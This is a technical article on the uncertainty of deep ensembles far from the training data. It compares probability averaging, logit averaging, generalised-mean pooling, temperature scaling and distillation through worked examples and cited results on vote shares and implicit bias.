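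The theorem's conclusion is still true, and it needs no assumption about zeros. In the outer region each logit is a straight line in α, so the softmax always converges as α grows, and any classes tied for the largest slope share the probability in fixed proportions. All four scores are continuous functions of the members' probabilities, so they converge too. The condition that matters is that every member has a unique largest slope, which makes the gradient vanish and determines the value of each limit.

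Ulmer and Cinà leave that value open. In their discussion they write that it remains to be explored how the stable level relates to the diversity of the members, and that their experiments suggest it depends on how much the members disagree. When every member has a unique largest slope, the vote shares answer the question exactly. The predictive entropy tends to the entropy of the vote shares, −Σ v_c log v_c. The mutual information tends to the same number, because the entropy of a one-hot vector is zero. The class variance tends to (1 − Σ v_c²)/K. For the five members above:

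| Score | α = 1 | Limit | Limit if unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.524 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Class variance | 0.084 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.862 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.338 | 0.673 | 0 |

The ensemble appears more certain far away than at α = 1 according to confidence and predictive entropy, but less certain according to class variance and mutual information. Mutual information has an advantage for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Near the data, where two classes overlap, all the members may correctly give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Confidence is 0.6 both in that case and at the distant input, but mutual information is 0 in the first case and 0.673 in the second. This advantage disappears if all the members choose the same class far away, because all four scores then indicate complete certainty.

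### One feature leads to at most two plateaus

The limit is even less sensitive to the input when only one feature d is scaled than when the whole input is. The slopes along a ray are the outputs of the network without its biases. When only feature d grows, the other features stay constant and act like biases, so the slopes are the bias-free network's outputs for an input with x_d in position d and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying x_d by a positive number multiplies all the slopes by that number and leaves the votes unchanged, so the limit depends only on the sign of x_d.

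Each member's vote therefore depends only on which feature grows and on whether its value is positive or negative, except in ties, where the constants also matter. Apart from ties, an ensemble on a table with 20 features has at most 40 different vote-share vectors for errors of this kind. If a patient's weight is wrong by an ever larger factor, the ensemble's probabilities approach the same limit whatever the patient's age, blood pressure or diagnosis. Those other features affect only how large the error must be before the probabilities are close to the limit.

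Ulmer and Cinà published their theorem at the 2021 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Ulmer repeats it in his 2024 thesis with the same assumption and conclusion, but changes the order of the scores and some of the notation. The thesis also corrects the paper's mistaken statement that entropy is highest when all the probability is on one class and lowest when the probabilities are equal. The theorem in the thesis still guarantees a fixed level without giving a formula for it.

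### The half-moons experiment

Ulmer and Cinà illustrate the theorem on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class. They trained on 500 points and validated on another 250. The single network had three hidden layers of 25 units, and the ensembles used the same settings. The Monte Carlo dropout network had four such layers and a dropout rate of about 0.2. One of the ensembles was an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ from one another. For each method, they mapped the uncertainty scores and the size of the scores' gradients.

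The maps for the single network, the dropout network and the plain ensemble show large areas of constant uncertainty that extend far beyond the data. The anchored ensemble has fewer of them, and it is the only method whose class variance changes much across the plane. With two classes, the class variance tends to v(1 − v), where v is the vote share of either class. This limit is 0 for a unanimous ensemble and 0.25 for an evenly split one. Class variance that stays low far from the data therefore suggests that the members mostly vote alike.

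Mutual information was lowest around the training points, as it should be, but it was also low in a tube-like region without data. This region was smaller with the plain ensemble and almost disappeared with the anchored ensemble. This ordering fits the vote-share formula, because more varied members should produce more split votes. To explain the difference between dropout and ensembles, Ulmer and Cinà cite work suggesting that methods like dropout tend to explore one group of similar solutions to the training problem, while separately trained networks often find several.

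The gradient did not shrink with distance in some narrow areas along the decision boundaries, where two classes have equal logits. A boundary that slopes across the plane doesn't contradict the theorem, since an input moving parallel to an axis eventually leaves it behind, though an input moving along the boundary does not. The boundaries of different ensemble members usually point in slightly different directions, so the area between them is a wedge that widens with distance. The members disagree inside the wedge at every distance and agree outside it. On a two-class problem in the plane, how often an ensemble stays uncertain therefore depends on the angles of these wedges.

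The experiment is small, and its evidence about the plateaus comes from looking at maps. It doesn't report vote shares, so it cannot test the formula directly.

### A test at a radius of 1,000

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested networks much further from the data and measured the spread of the members' predictions. They generated two-dimensional data for two classes that differed only in their distance from the origin. Nearly all the points were within a radius of about 30 in one dataset and 20 in the other. They trained ReLU networks on between 250 and 10,000 points and tested them at 130 locations between radii of 700 and 1,000, along five directions. Their uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the probability of class 1 across ensemble members or dropout passes.

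For both methods, the score was approximately 0 at these distances, regardless of training set size. If every member's output is one-hot, the standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)), which is 0.4 when one member in five disagrees with the rest and 0.1 when one in a hundred does. So all or very nearly all members must have agreed in each of the five directions.

Both datasets made agreement likely, because the points of class 2 extend further out and the formulas that generated the data put the probability of class 2 above 0.999999 by a radius of 80. A member that was certain of class 2 at radius 1,000 was therefore right under those formulas, although it had no training data at that distance. Grefsrud and colleagues still wanted the uncertainty to rise there, out of the same caution that makes 1/K a sensible target. Their two non-neural methods, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture,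 gave higher uncertainty on the distant points.

Grefsrud and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the two classes had identical distributions, so neither class should have won in any direction. Only the Dirichlet process mixture gave high uncertainty far from the data. They warn against generalising from three synthetic datasets, but the result shows that the spread among members can be low far from the data even when no pattern in the data favours one class.

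## Averaging logits: the ensemble becomes one overconfident network

An ensemble can also average its members' logits and then apply a single softmax. Engineers use both orders, which often give similar predictions near the data but not far along a ray. They differ there because the averaged logits are the output of one larger ReLU network, whose confidence tends to 1 like that of any other.

### Members side by side form one network

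Averaging the logits of M ReLU networks with the same number of layers gives the same output as one ordinary ReLU network. Each hidden layer of this network holds the units of every member, with zero weights between units of different members. Its last layer adds up the members' logits for each class and divides by M. If the members are equally wide, the combined network has M times as many hidden units as each of them. Extra layers can extend a shallower member by copying its last hidden values, which a ReLU leaves unchanged because they are never negative.

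In the outer region of the combined network, the logit of class k is

z̄ₖ(αx) = αs̄ₖ + āₖ

where s̄ₖ and āₖ are the means of the members' slopes and biases. The argument of Hein and colleagues then applies directly. If one class has a larger mean slope than every other, its probability tends to 1. Probability averaging escapes this because each member's softmax comes before the mean, and the softmax is not piecewise linear.

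The exception is a tie between the largest mean slopes. Two members with slopes of (2, 0) and (0, 2) have mean slopes of (1, 1), so the ensemble's confidence approaches a limit set by the mean biases, which is 0.5 without biases. The tie must be exact. With slopes of (2, 0) and (0, 2.1), the ensemble still becomes certain of the second class, but only very far along the ray.

In the five-member example used for probability averaging, the mean logit slopes are 1.5 for A, 2.6 for B and 0 for C. Under logit averaging, confidence in B therefore tends to 1, while probability averaging gives A the highest limiting confidence, 0.6.

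| α | A, logits averaged | B, logits averaged | A, probabilities averaged | B, probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 20 | below 10⁻⁹ | above 0.99999 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Disagreement between members still delays the limit. The gap between the two largest mean slopes is 1.1, whereas the members' own slope gaps average 2.5. If the members' slopes are independent draws from one distribution that favours no class, the differences between mean slopes shrink roughly like 1/√M, so a hundred members need about ten times the distance that one needs to reach the same confidence. If the expected slopes differ between classes, the gap approaches the difference between the two largest expected slopes, and once it is close, further members add no delay.

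Logit averaging can also make an ensemble reach high confidence at a smaller α than any of its members. Take two members with logit slopes of (2, 1.9, 0) and (2, 0, 1.9). Both predict the first class with a slope gap of only 0.1, and each reaches a confidence of 0.999 at about α = 69. The mean slopes are 2, 0.95 and 0.95, so the gap is 1.05 and the ensemble reaches 0.999 at about α = 7.2, where each member's own confidence is 0.67. The gap widens because the members have the same top class but different runners-up, so averaging lowers the largest competing slope from 1.9 to 0.95. Probability averaging cannot have this effect, since its confidence never exceeds the mean of the members' confidences.

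### Why a steep member can outvote a majority

The three members that vote for A have slopes for A that exceed their slopes for B by 1, 2 and 0.5, or 3.5 in total. For members 4 and 5, the slope for B is larger by 6 and 3, or 9 in total, and member 4 alone outweighs the three that vote for A. When probabilities are averaged instead, the softmax limits each member's contribution to at most 1/M.

Multiplying all of a member's last-layer weights by a positive constant multiplies its slopes by the same constant without changing its vote. If member 4 had slopes of 0, 0.4 and 0, it would still vote for B, but the mean slopes would be 1.5 for A and 1.48 for B, and the ensemble would become certain of A. No ensemble size protects against one very steep member. A single member that favours B by 100 outweighs 99 members that each favour A by 1.

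Logit averaging can pick a class that no member ranks first. Two members with slopes (10, 9, 0) and (0, 9, 10) rank the first and third classes first, respectively, but their mean slopes are (5, 9, 5). Logit averaging therefore gives the second class a probability of 0.965 at α = 1, and this tends to 1 as α grows. Probability averaging gives it 0.269 at α = 1, and this tends to 0 while the other two classes approach 0.5 each.

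The size of a network's logits depends partly on how it was trained. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) trained models to decode speech from brain recordings, using logits averaged over repeated trials. On single trials, these models produced logits much larger than their accuracy justified, although on some tasks they were at least as accurate as models trained one trial at a time. In an ensemble with conventionally trained models, such a model could have an outsized influence on the averaged logits.

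A member whose output is constant in its outer region adds nothing to the differences between mean slopes. If the other four members vote for A, the constant member reduces their mean slope gap by a fifth, but the limiting confidence is still 1, compared with 0.867 in the earlier example of probability averaging.

### Logit averaging as a geometric mean of probabilities

Logit averaging is also a way of averaging probabilities. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the class's logit minus a term that is the same for every class. Averaging log-probabilities therefore gives the mean logits minus a common constant, which the final softmax ignores. So logit averaging takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1:

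p̃ₖ = (1/Z) (pₖ⁽¹⁾ × … × pₖ⁽ᴹ⁾)^(1/M)

where Z is the sum of the geometric means over all classes. Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling, and they call ordinary probability averaging linear pooling. For the two members with logits of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the mean logits are 1, 1 and 0. Either calculation gives probabilities of 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, compared with 0.439, 0.410 and 0.151 for probability averaging. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) adds the logits of two models instead of averaging them, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. It doubles the slope gap, so the ensemble becomes certain at half the distance.

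*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes logarithmic pooling as pessimistic and even dictatorial, because one member that gives a class a probability near zero can pull the pooled probability of that class close to zero. Far along a ray, each member's probability goes to zero for every class except the one it votes for. If two members vote differently, the geometric mean of their limiting one-hot vectors is zero for every class and cannot be rescaled to sum to one. The limit of logit averaging therefore depends on how fast each probability goes to zero, which cannot be determined from the vote shares.

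A class's deficit in a member is the member's largest slope minus its slope for that class. In the outer region, the member's probability for the class shrinks like exp(−α × deficit). In the example, the five members' deficits for A are 0, 0, 0, 6 and 3, which average 1.8. The mean deficits for B and C are 0.7 and 3.3. The geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class shrinks like exp(−α × mean deficit), so B wins, again with an advantage of 1.1 over A.

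### Means of order r

Razafindralambo and colleagues treat both kinds of pooling as cases of one formula. The generalised mean of order r gives class k the score

((1/M) Σₘ (pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾)ʳ)^(1/r)

and divides the scores by their sum. Order 1 is the arithmetic mean and order −1 the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as r goes to 0, and the maximum and the minimum are the limits as r goes to plus and minus infinity.

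Their results concern the likelihood of observed data. The limits along a ray follow instead from the earlier argument. The derivation below assumes that every member has a unique largest slope.

If r is positive, raising a probability that tends to 0 or 1 to the power r does not change its limit. The mean of these powers tends to the vote share vₖ, and the pooled probability of class k tends to

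vₖ^(1/r) / Σⱼ vⱼ^(1/r)

If r = 0, the class with the smallest mean deficit takes all the probability, as shown above. If r is negative, the smallest probabilities dominate the mean, so the score of class k shrinks like exp(−α × largest deficit). The class whose largest deficit is smallest then takes all the probability, unless two classes tie. In the example, the largest deficits are 6 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, so B again takes all the probability.

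| Order r | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (logit averaging) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| 1 (probability averaging) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.449 |
| Infinity (maximum) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The limit jumps from near-certainty in A for small positive r to certainty in B at r = 0 because α goes to infinity while r stays fixed. For r = 0.01, the pooled prediction is B with confidence above 0.99999 at α = 50. It changes to A at about α = 108, and by α = 200 the confidence in A is just as high. Pooling with a small positive r therefore behaves like logit averaging at any distance a user is likely to encounter, and like an exaggerated majority vote at larger distances.

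When all members vote for one class, that class has a share of 1 and a deficit of 0, so every formula gives a limit of 1, whatever the order.

Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that when predictions are pooled by a generalised mean of order r between 0 and 1, the pooled log-likelihood at any point is at least the mean of the members' log-likelihoods (Theorem 3.1). Since the logarithm is concave, the log of the generalised mean is at least the mean of the logs when r ≥ 0. Generalised means also increase with r, so for r ≤ 1 the pooled scores add up to at most 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 cannot lower them. Theorem 3.2 shows that the guarantee fails for every order outside this range. One counterexample takes the minimum of the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.01, 0.99) when the first class is correct. The pooled log-likelihood is −2.40, slightly below the members' mean of −2.36.

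The guarantee only compares the ensemble with its own members, so it implies little about confidence far from the data. If A is the correct class in the five-member example, the members' mean cross-entropy loss grows like 1.8α and the loss of logit averaging grows like 1.1α. Logit averaging therefore satisfies the theorem even as its confidence in the wrong class approaches 1. The loss of probability averaging tends to −log 0.6, or 0.51, and stays bounded whenever at least one member votes for the correct class. If B is correct, logit averaging does better, since its loss tends to 0 and the loss of probability averaging tends to 0.92.

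They also measured the best order on held-out test data, using five ensembles of ten networks for each experiment. The best order was between 1.2 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100 photographs, between 0.6 and 1 on IMDb film reviews, and between 0.3 and 0.5 on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in which about two thirds of the examples belong to one class. Neither logit averaging nor probability averaging was consistently better. Vote shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give a limiting confidence of 0.57 at order 1.4 and 0.73 at order 0.4, so choosing the order on ordinary test data also unintentionally determines how confident the ensemble will be far from that data.

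### Temperature before and after averaging

Temperature scaling only delays a single network's approach to full confidence along the ray. In an ensemble, its effect on the limiting confidence depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compare two ways of scaling the members before averaging. Each member can have its own temperature, or all members can share one that minimises the loss of the averaged prediction. Dividing a member's logits by a positive number does not change its vote, so neither method changes the limit of probability averaging, but both can change the prediction at finite distances. In the five-member example, which has no biases, the ensemble with a shared temperature of 10 gives exactly the same prediction at distance α as the unscaled ensemble gives at α/10.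 Its prediction therefore changes from B to A at about α = 17 instead of 1.71. Fredsgaard and Schmidt point out that scaling before averaging can change the ensemble's predicted class for this reason.

Separate temperatures have a larger effect on logit averaging because they change the weight of each member's slopes. If members 4 and 5 have a temperature of 3 and the others have 1, the total preference for B falls from 9 to 3, below the 3.5 for A, so the limit changes from certainty in B to certainty in A. A shared temperature cannot do this because it divides all the mean slopes by the same number.

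Alternatively, an engineer can average the probabilities first, raise each average to the power 1/T and rescale. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, recommend this procedure and call it pool-then-calibrate. The limiting probability of class k is then

vₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ vⱼ^(1/T)

This is the same limit as for a generalised mean of order T, although the two differ at finite distances. For T = 2 the example gives A a probability of 0.551. A very high temperature brings the limit close to one divided by the number of classes that received at least one vote. Classes without votes still have a limit of 0, and a unanimous ensemble keeps a limit of 1 because 1 to any power is 1.

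In practice, the fitted temperature may raise the limiting confidence instead of lowering it. Rahaman and Thiery report that the best temperature was consistently below 1 in their experiments, because averaged predictions tended to be underconfident on ordinary data. For illustration, T = 0.5 raises the limiting confidence in the example from 0.6 to 0.692, and that of a four-to-one vote from 0.8 to 0.941.

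Their CIFAR-100 results show where the underconfidence comes from. They used expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 |
| Single networks, each with a fitted temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 |
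| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4 | 3.4 |

Averaging raises accuracy without raising confidence, which helps when the members are overconfident and hurts when they are well calibrated. Wu and Gales (2021) showed in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that calibrated members need not form a calibrated ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that applying a shared temperature before averaging performs about as well as applying a single temperature afterwards. The two methods therefore perform similarly near the data, but only applying the temperature afterwards changes the limit of the confidence far along the ray.

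### Weight averaging and distillation

Engineers often try to compress an ensemble into one network to avoid running every member. If that network is a ReLU classifier with one softmax at the end, the limit for single networks applies to it, and any uncertainty the ensemble had in the limit disappears.

Weight averaging takes the mean of the networks' weights instead of their outputs. *BUMP* (2026) describes two common versions. Stochastic weight averaging uses several points along one training run, and a model soup combines several networks that start from the same initial weights and are then trained further with different settings. The result has the same architecture as a single member, so the theorem applies to it directly.

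If the members differ only in their last layer, weight averaging and logit averaging are the same, because the logits are linear in the last-layer weights. Otherwise they can differ completely. Take a network with hidden values ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) that it copies to its two logits, and a second network that computes the same function with its hidden units in the opposite order. Averaging their outputs changes nothing, but averaging their weights gives two identical hidden units, each equal to ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2), and two identical logits. The averaged network therefore has a confidence of 0.5 on every input. Two rows of V are identical, so the theorem's condition fails, but the network can no longer classify inputs. Such mismatches are less likely when the members start from common weights.

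Distillation trains one student network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities on a set of inputs. A student can match probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 closely wherever it has training inputs. To keep them along a whole ray, it would need exactly equal slopes for the two classes and a bias difference of log 1.5, or 0.405. If training leaves a slope difference of 0.01 in favour of A, the student's confidence in A is 0.62 at α = 10, 0.80 at α = 100 and 0.99997 at α = 1000. If the error has the opposite sign, the student becomes certain of B. A student that averaged the probabilities from M separate sets of logits, each with its own softmax, would avoid this because the vote-share formula would apply to its outputs.

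*Beyond Interaction Capacity* (2026) proves that, with two classes, the loss of the averaged logits is never higher than the members' mean loss on the same example. The paper notes that this result does not directly cover averaged parameters or a student that only approximates the ensemble.

### Measured comparisons near the data

Logit averaging can still be a good choice for ordinary inputs. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, combined networks that each take only one kind of input, such as the sound or the picture of a video. On CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, logit averaging was the most accurate method at every ensemble size from two to eight. Probability averaging was the least accurate, and fitting a temperature for each kind of input before averaging the probabilities fell in between.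 One audio and one video network with averaged logits reached 71.1% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for two video networks and 58.2% for two audio networks.

They also measured calibration for ensembles of two and ten. The ImageNet rows below come from an artificial task in which each example is two photographs of the same class. Each kind of network trained on its own share of the data. The last column gives the error for logit averaging, then for probability averaging.

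| Task | Calibration error of single networks | Two members | Ten members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 3% and 97% of the data | 0.334 and 0.083 | 0.031 / 0.216 | 0.028 / 0.127 |
| ImageNet, 50% and 50% | 0.117 and 0.117 | 0.024 / 0.121 | 0.029 / 0.172 |
| CREMA-D, all the data for both | 0.243 and 0.141 | 0.032 / 0.101 | 0.037 / 0.105 |
| CREMA-D, video trained on 33% | 0.243 and 0.474 | 0.260 / 0.128 | 0.193 / 0.078 |

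Logit averaging is much better calibrated than probability averaging in the first three rows, but worse in the last. The video networks in that row were badly calibrated themselves, and probability averaging probably helped by limiting how far their logits could move the result. Probability averaging also had lower error when the video networks trained on only 10% of the data.

Burenko and Vetrov suggest that networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, so the larger logits of a correct network can override the others' mistakes. Member 4 overrides the majority in the example by the same mechanism. Near the data, the size of a logit gives some information about whether the network is right, because training rewarded large logits for correct answers, but training did not test the slopes in this way far along a ray.

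*HEDGE* (2026), a five-model detector of AI-generated images, averages logits for a related reason. The softmax compresses large differences between logits into probabilities close to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly the models disagree. In the limit, that same compression keeps a steep member from deciding the result alone when probabilities are averaged. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also prefers logit averaging, partly because it keeps forecasts further from 0.5 when separate trials agree, but describes this preference as empirical. Its comparisons did not show a consistent advantage over the arithmetic mean.

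Other results are also mixed. *StableTTA* (2026) finds logit averaging generally more effective for combining several passes through one image model. It also includes an example of three logit vectors for which majority voting, probability averaging and logit averaging all give different classes. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, several ways of combining two models had accuracies on familiar data within one another's confidence intervals. Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham compared logit and probability averaging on balanced and imbalanced datasets in *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data*. According to Razafindralambo and colleagues' summary, the better method depended on the dataset, and logit averaging had an advantage where a few classes account for most of the examples.

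*Ensembles of Classifiers* helps explain why no method is always best. Under cross-entropy loss, averaging logits reduces variance (the part of the error that differs between training runs) but doesn't change bias (the part the runs share). Averaging probabilities can raise or lower bias, and tended to lower it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Logits can also serve as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, scored each image by the ensemble's largest averaged probability and then by its largest averaged logit. They measured how often a familiar image outranked an unfamiliar one, where 50% is chance. For ordinary deep ensembles, the logit score did better in all eight of their comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. On ImageNet, for example, it raised the figure from 82.7% to 85.8% when the unfamiliar images were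 very different from the familiar ones. They also found that the members' logits had similar scales on image data, so no member dominated the average there. Along the ray of the five-member example, however, the largest averaged logit is 2.6α, which grows without limit, so beyond some distance this score ranks an input as more familiar than any training example.

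## What decides whether members agree far from the data

Whether the members of a deep ensemble agree far along a ray depends on how much of the randomness in their initial weights and the order of their training examples remains in their slopes after training. Exact results for linear classifiers and for very wide networks lead to opposite conclusions. For deployed networks, the evidence is incomplete.

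### Linear classifiers on separable data

A linear classifier for two classes needs only one weight vector w, and it predicts class 1 when w · x is positive. The value w · x is the difference between the two logits at x and also the difference between their slopes along the ray through x. A training set is linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly. When there are more features than examples, infinitely many directions of w separate the data, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out. Members could therefore fit the training set perfectly and still predict different classes at a distant point.

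Gradient descent on the logistic loss removes most of this freedom. The loss on an example shrinks as the example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary, but it never reaches zero, so on separable data the weights grow forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that they grow in one particular direction:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

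Here t is training time, and ŵ is the shortest vector that puts every example on the correct side with ŵ · x at least 1 in absolute value. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary through the origin lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. For almost every dataset, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, because each example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary. Late in training, only the nearest examples noticeably affect the weights, and w becomes approximately a combination of them.

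The initial weights and the step size affect only ρ(t), provided the step is small enough. Every member's direction therefore tends to that of ŵ, and all members eventually predict the same class at any x where ŵ · x is not zero. The limiting confidence of a fully trained ensemble is then 1, however many members it has. Soudry and colleagues proved a version for K classes, which gives the same conclusion whenever one class has a larger ŵₖ · x than the others. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), fully connected networks with several layers but no ReLUs have the same bias under the exponential loss.

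However, the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement among members trained with adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. When Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Adam, a popular adaptive optimiser, it had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes through the data. They also describe follow-up work in which the limiting direction of AdaGrad, another adaptive optimiser, can depend on the initial weights and the step size.

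### What remains of the random start at finite training time

The training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w and its limit, the direction of ŵ, falls only like 1/log t. The initial weights matter most in directions orthogonal to the training inputs. Each gradient is a weighted sum of those inputs, so it has no component in these directions, and w keeps its random initial values there throughout training.

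For example, suppose the training set has two points, (1, 0) in class 1 and (−1, 0) in class 2. The maximum-margin vector is (1, 0). The second feature is always zero, so training never changes the second weight, w₂. Suppose each member draws w₂ from a standard normal distribution, starts w₁ at 0, and trains by gradient descent with very small steps. If t is the number of steps times the step size, w₁ reaches 5 at about t = 76 and 10 at about t = 11,000.

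On the ray through (1, s), a member votes for class 1 if w₁ + s·w₂ is positive. In a large ensemble, the vote share of class 1 is Φ(w₁/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. On the ray through (1, 1), the share is practically 1 once w₁ = 5. The ray through (1, 10) points mostly along the unseen feature, and the share there is 0.69 at t = 76 and 0.84 at t = 11,000. It would reach 0.99 only at about t = 6 billion. On the ray through (0, 1), the share is 0.5 at every t.

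Real data have such directions too. The corner pixels in MNIST are black in every image, so if black is stored as 0, a linear classifier's weights on those pixels never receive a gradient. On an input with bright corners, each member's logits would depend on its random initial weights for those pixels.

### Very wide networks near their initial weights

The initial weights have a more lasting effect under the squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between output and target. Its minimum is at finite weights, and *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that for such losses, where gradient descent ends up depends on where it started. An engineer can still build a two-class classifier with this loss by training one output f(x) towards +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2, and treating f(x) as the logit difference.

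If the hidden layers are very wide, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, and the trained network has a closed form. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from this known result:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)), where Q(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

Here f₀ is the network's output before training, and X and Y are the training inputs and targets. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the output at x and at x′ with respect to the weights. It measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output at x. In the limit of infinite width, Θ is the same for every member and doesn't change during training, so members disagree only because their f₀ differ.

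At infinite width, f₀ is a Gaussian process with mean zero and some covariance K, meaning that its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The trained outputs are normal too, and Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write their mean μ and variance s² as

μ(x) = Q(x) Y

s²(x) = K(x, x) + Q(x) K(X, X) Q(x)ᵀ − 2 Q(x) K(X, x)

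A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) whatever its weights are. The gradient with respect to the weights scales in the same way, so Θ(αx, X) is α times Θ(x, X), and both μ and s grow in proportion to α. Their ratio is constant along the ray. A member votes for class 1 when its output is positive, so in a large ensemble the vote share of class 1 is

Φ(μ(x) / s(x))

at every distance. With biases, the ratio varies at first and then settles to a constant. If s is positive and μ is not zero, the limiting confidence of an infinitely large ensemble is strictly between 0.5 and 1.

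The two-point example shows how the share depends on direction. For one hidden layer without biases and the weight scaling that Kobayashi and colleagues use, two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ have

K = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π and Θ = K + (π − θ) cos θ/π

For the training points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the mean output at x is x₁, so the average wide network is the maximum-margin classifier. But the individual members scatter around it.

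| Angle between the ray and (1, 0) | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Vote share of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.486 | 0.962 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.673 | 0.853 |
| 60° | 0.500 | 0.809 | 0.732 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.921 | 0.5 |

The standard deviation is zero on the ray through a training point, because every member fits the target there and scaling the input only scales the output. Elsewhere on this half of the plane, the share of members that agree falls as the ray turns away from the training data, but five members would still all agree about 45% of the time at 45°.

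The share also depends on the size of the targets relative to the random initial function. Training towards +2 and −2 doubles the mean without changing the standard deviation, which raises the share at 45° from 0.853 to 0.982. He et al. found that the scale of the targets was an important setting in their classification experiments, and that changing it could trade performance on familiar inputs against performance on unfamiliar ones.

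Subtracting the initial function f₀ from each member before training removes the disagreement at infinite width. At finite width some remains because the kernel Θ varies between members, which adds a variance proportional to one over the width. Kobayashi and colleagues separated the variance due to the initial function from that due to the kernel on a small regression problem in the plane, using 300 networks with 512 hidden units. The variance from the initial function reached about 0.11 and varied with distance from the data points, while the variance from the kernel reached about 0.03 and varied with the angle to them.

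They then tested whether these effects survive ordinary training. Subtracting the initial function from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 62.7% to 57.0%. The probability that an unfamiliar scene photograph ranked as more uncertain than a familiar image fell from 88% to 79%, but for images of house numbers it stayed near 55%. Kobayashi and colleagues report that removing one source of initial randomness also changed the detection of unfamiliar images in a large network, a WideResNet 28-10 trained with the cross-entropy loss until the training loss was almost zero. So ordinary training does not erase the random start. But these experiments measured how images rank by uncertainty, and a small random remainder could change a ranking without changing any member's vote far along a ray.

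### Why ordinary members may still vote alike

Most classifiers have finite width, train on the cross-entropy loss and stop after a fixed number of steps, so neither theory fits them exactly. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, which include ReLU networks without biases, and observed the predicted growth in margins on MNIST and CIFAR. But Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can reach the same maximum margin in many ways. Two such solutions may have different slopes far from the data, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that deep members agree there.

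Training for longer does make each member certain at a shorter distance along a ray. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the size of its last-layer weights grew from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 27.5 after 4,000. Over the same period, validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger logits increase the loss on the remaining mistakes. If the earlier layers and the direction of the last layer had stayed fixed, this growth would have doubled the slope gap and cut the distance at which the network reached a given confidence by about half.

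Members can also agree because they rely on the same features. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to depend on the simplest feature that separates the classes, even when other features would serve as well. As a linear analogue, suppose the training points are (2, 1) in class 1 and (−2, −1) in class 2. Either feature alone separates them, and the maximum-margin vector is ŵ = (0.4, 0.2). On the ray through (1, −1) the features indicate different classes, but ŵ · x is positive there, at 0.2 for x = (1, −1), because the first feature is larger in the training data. Every fully trained member therefore predicts class 1. If some members used only the second feature, the ensemble would split on this ray, but every member would still classify the training data correctly.

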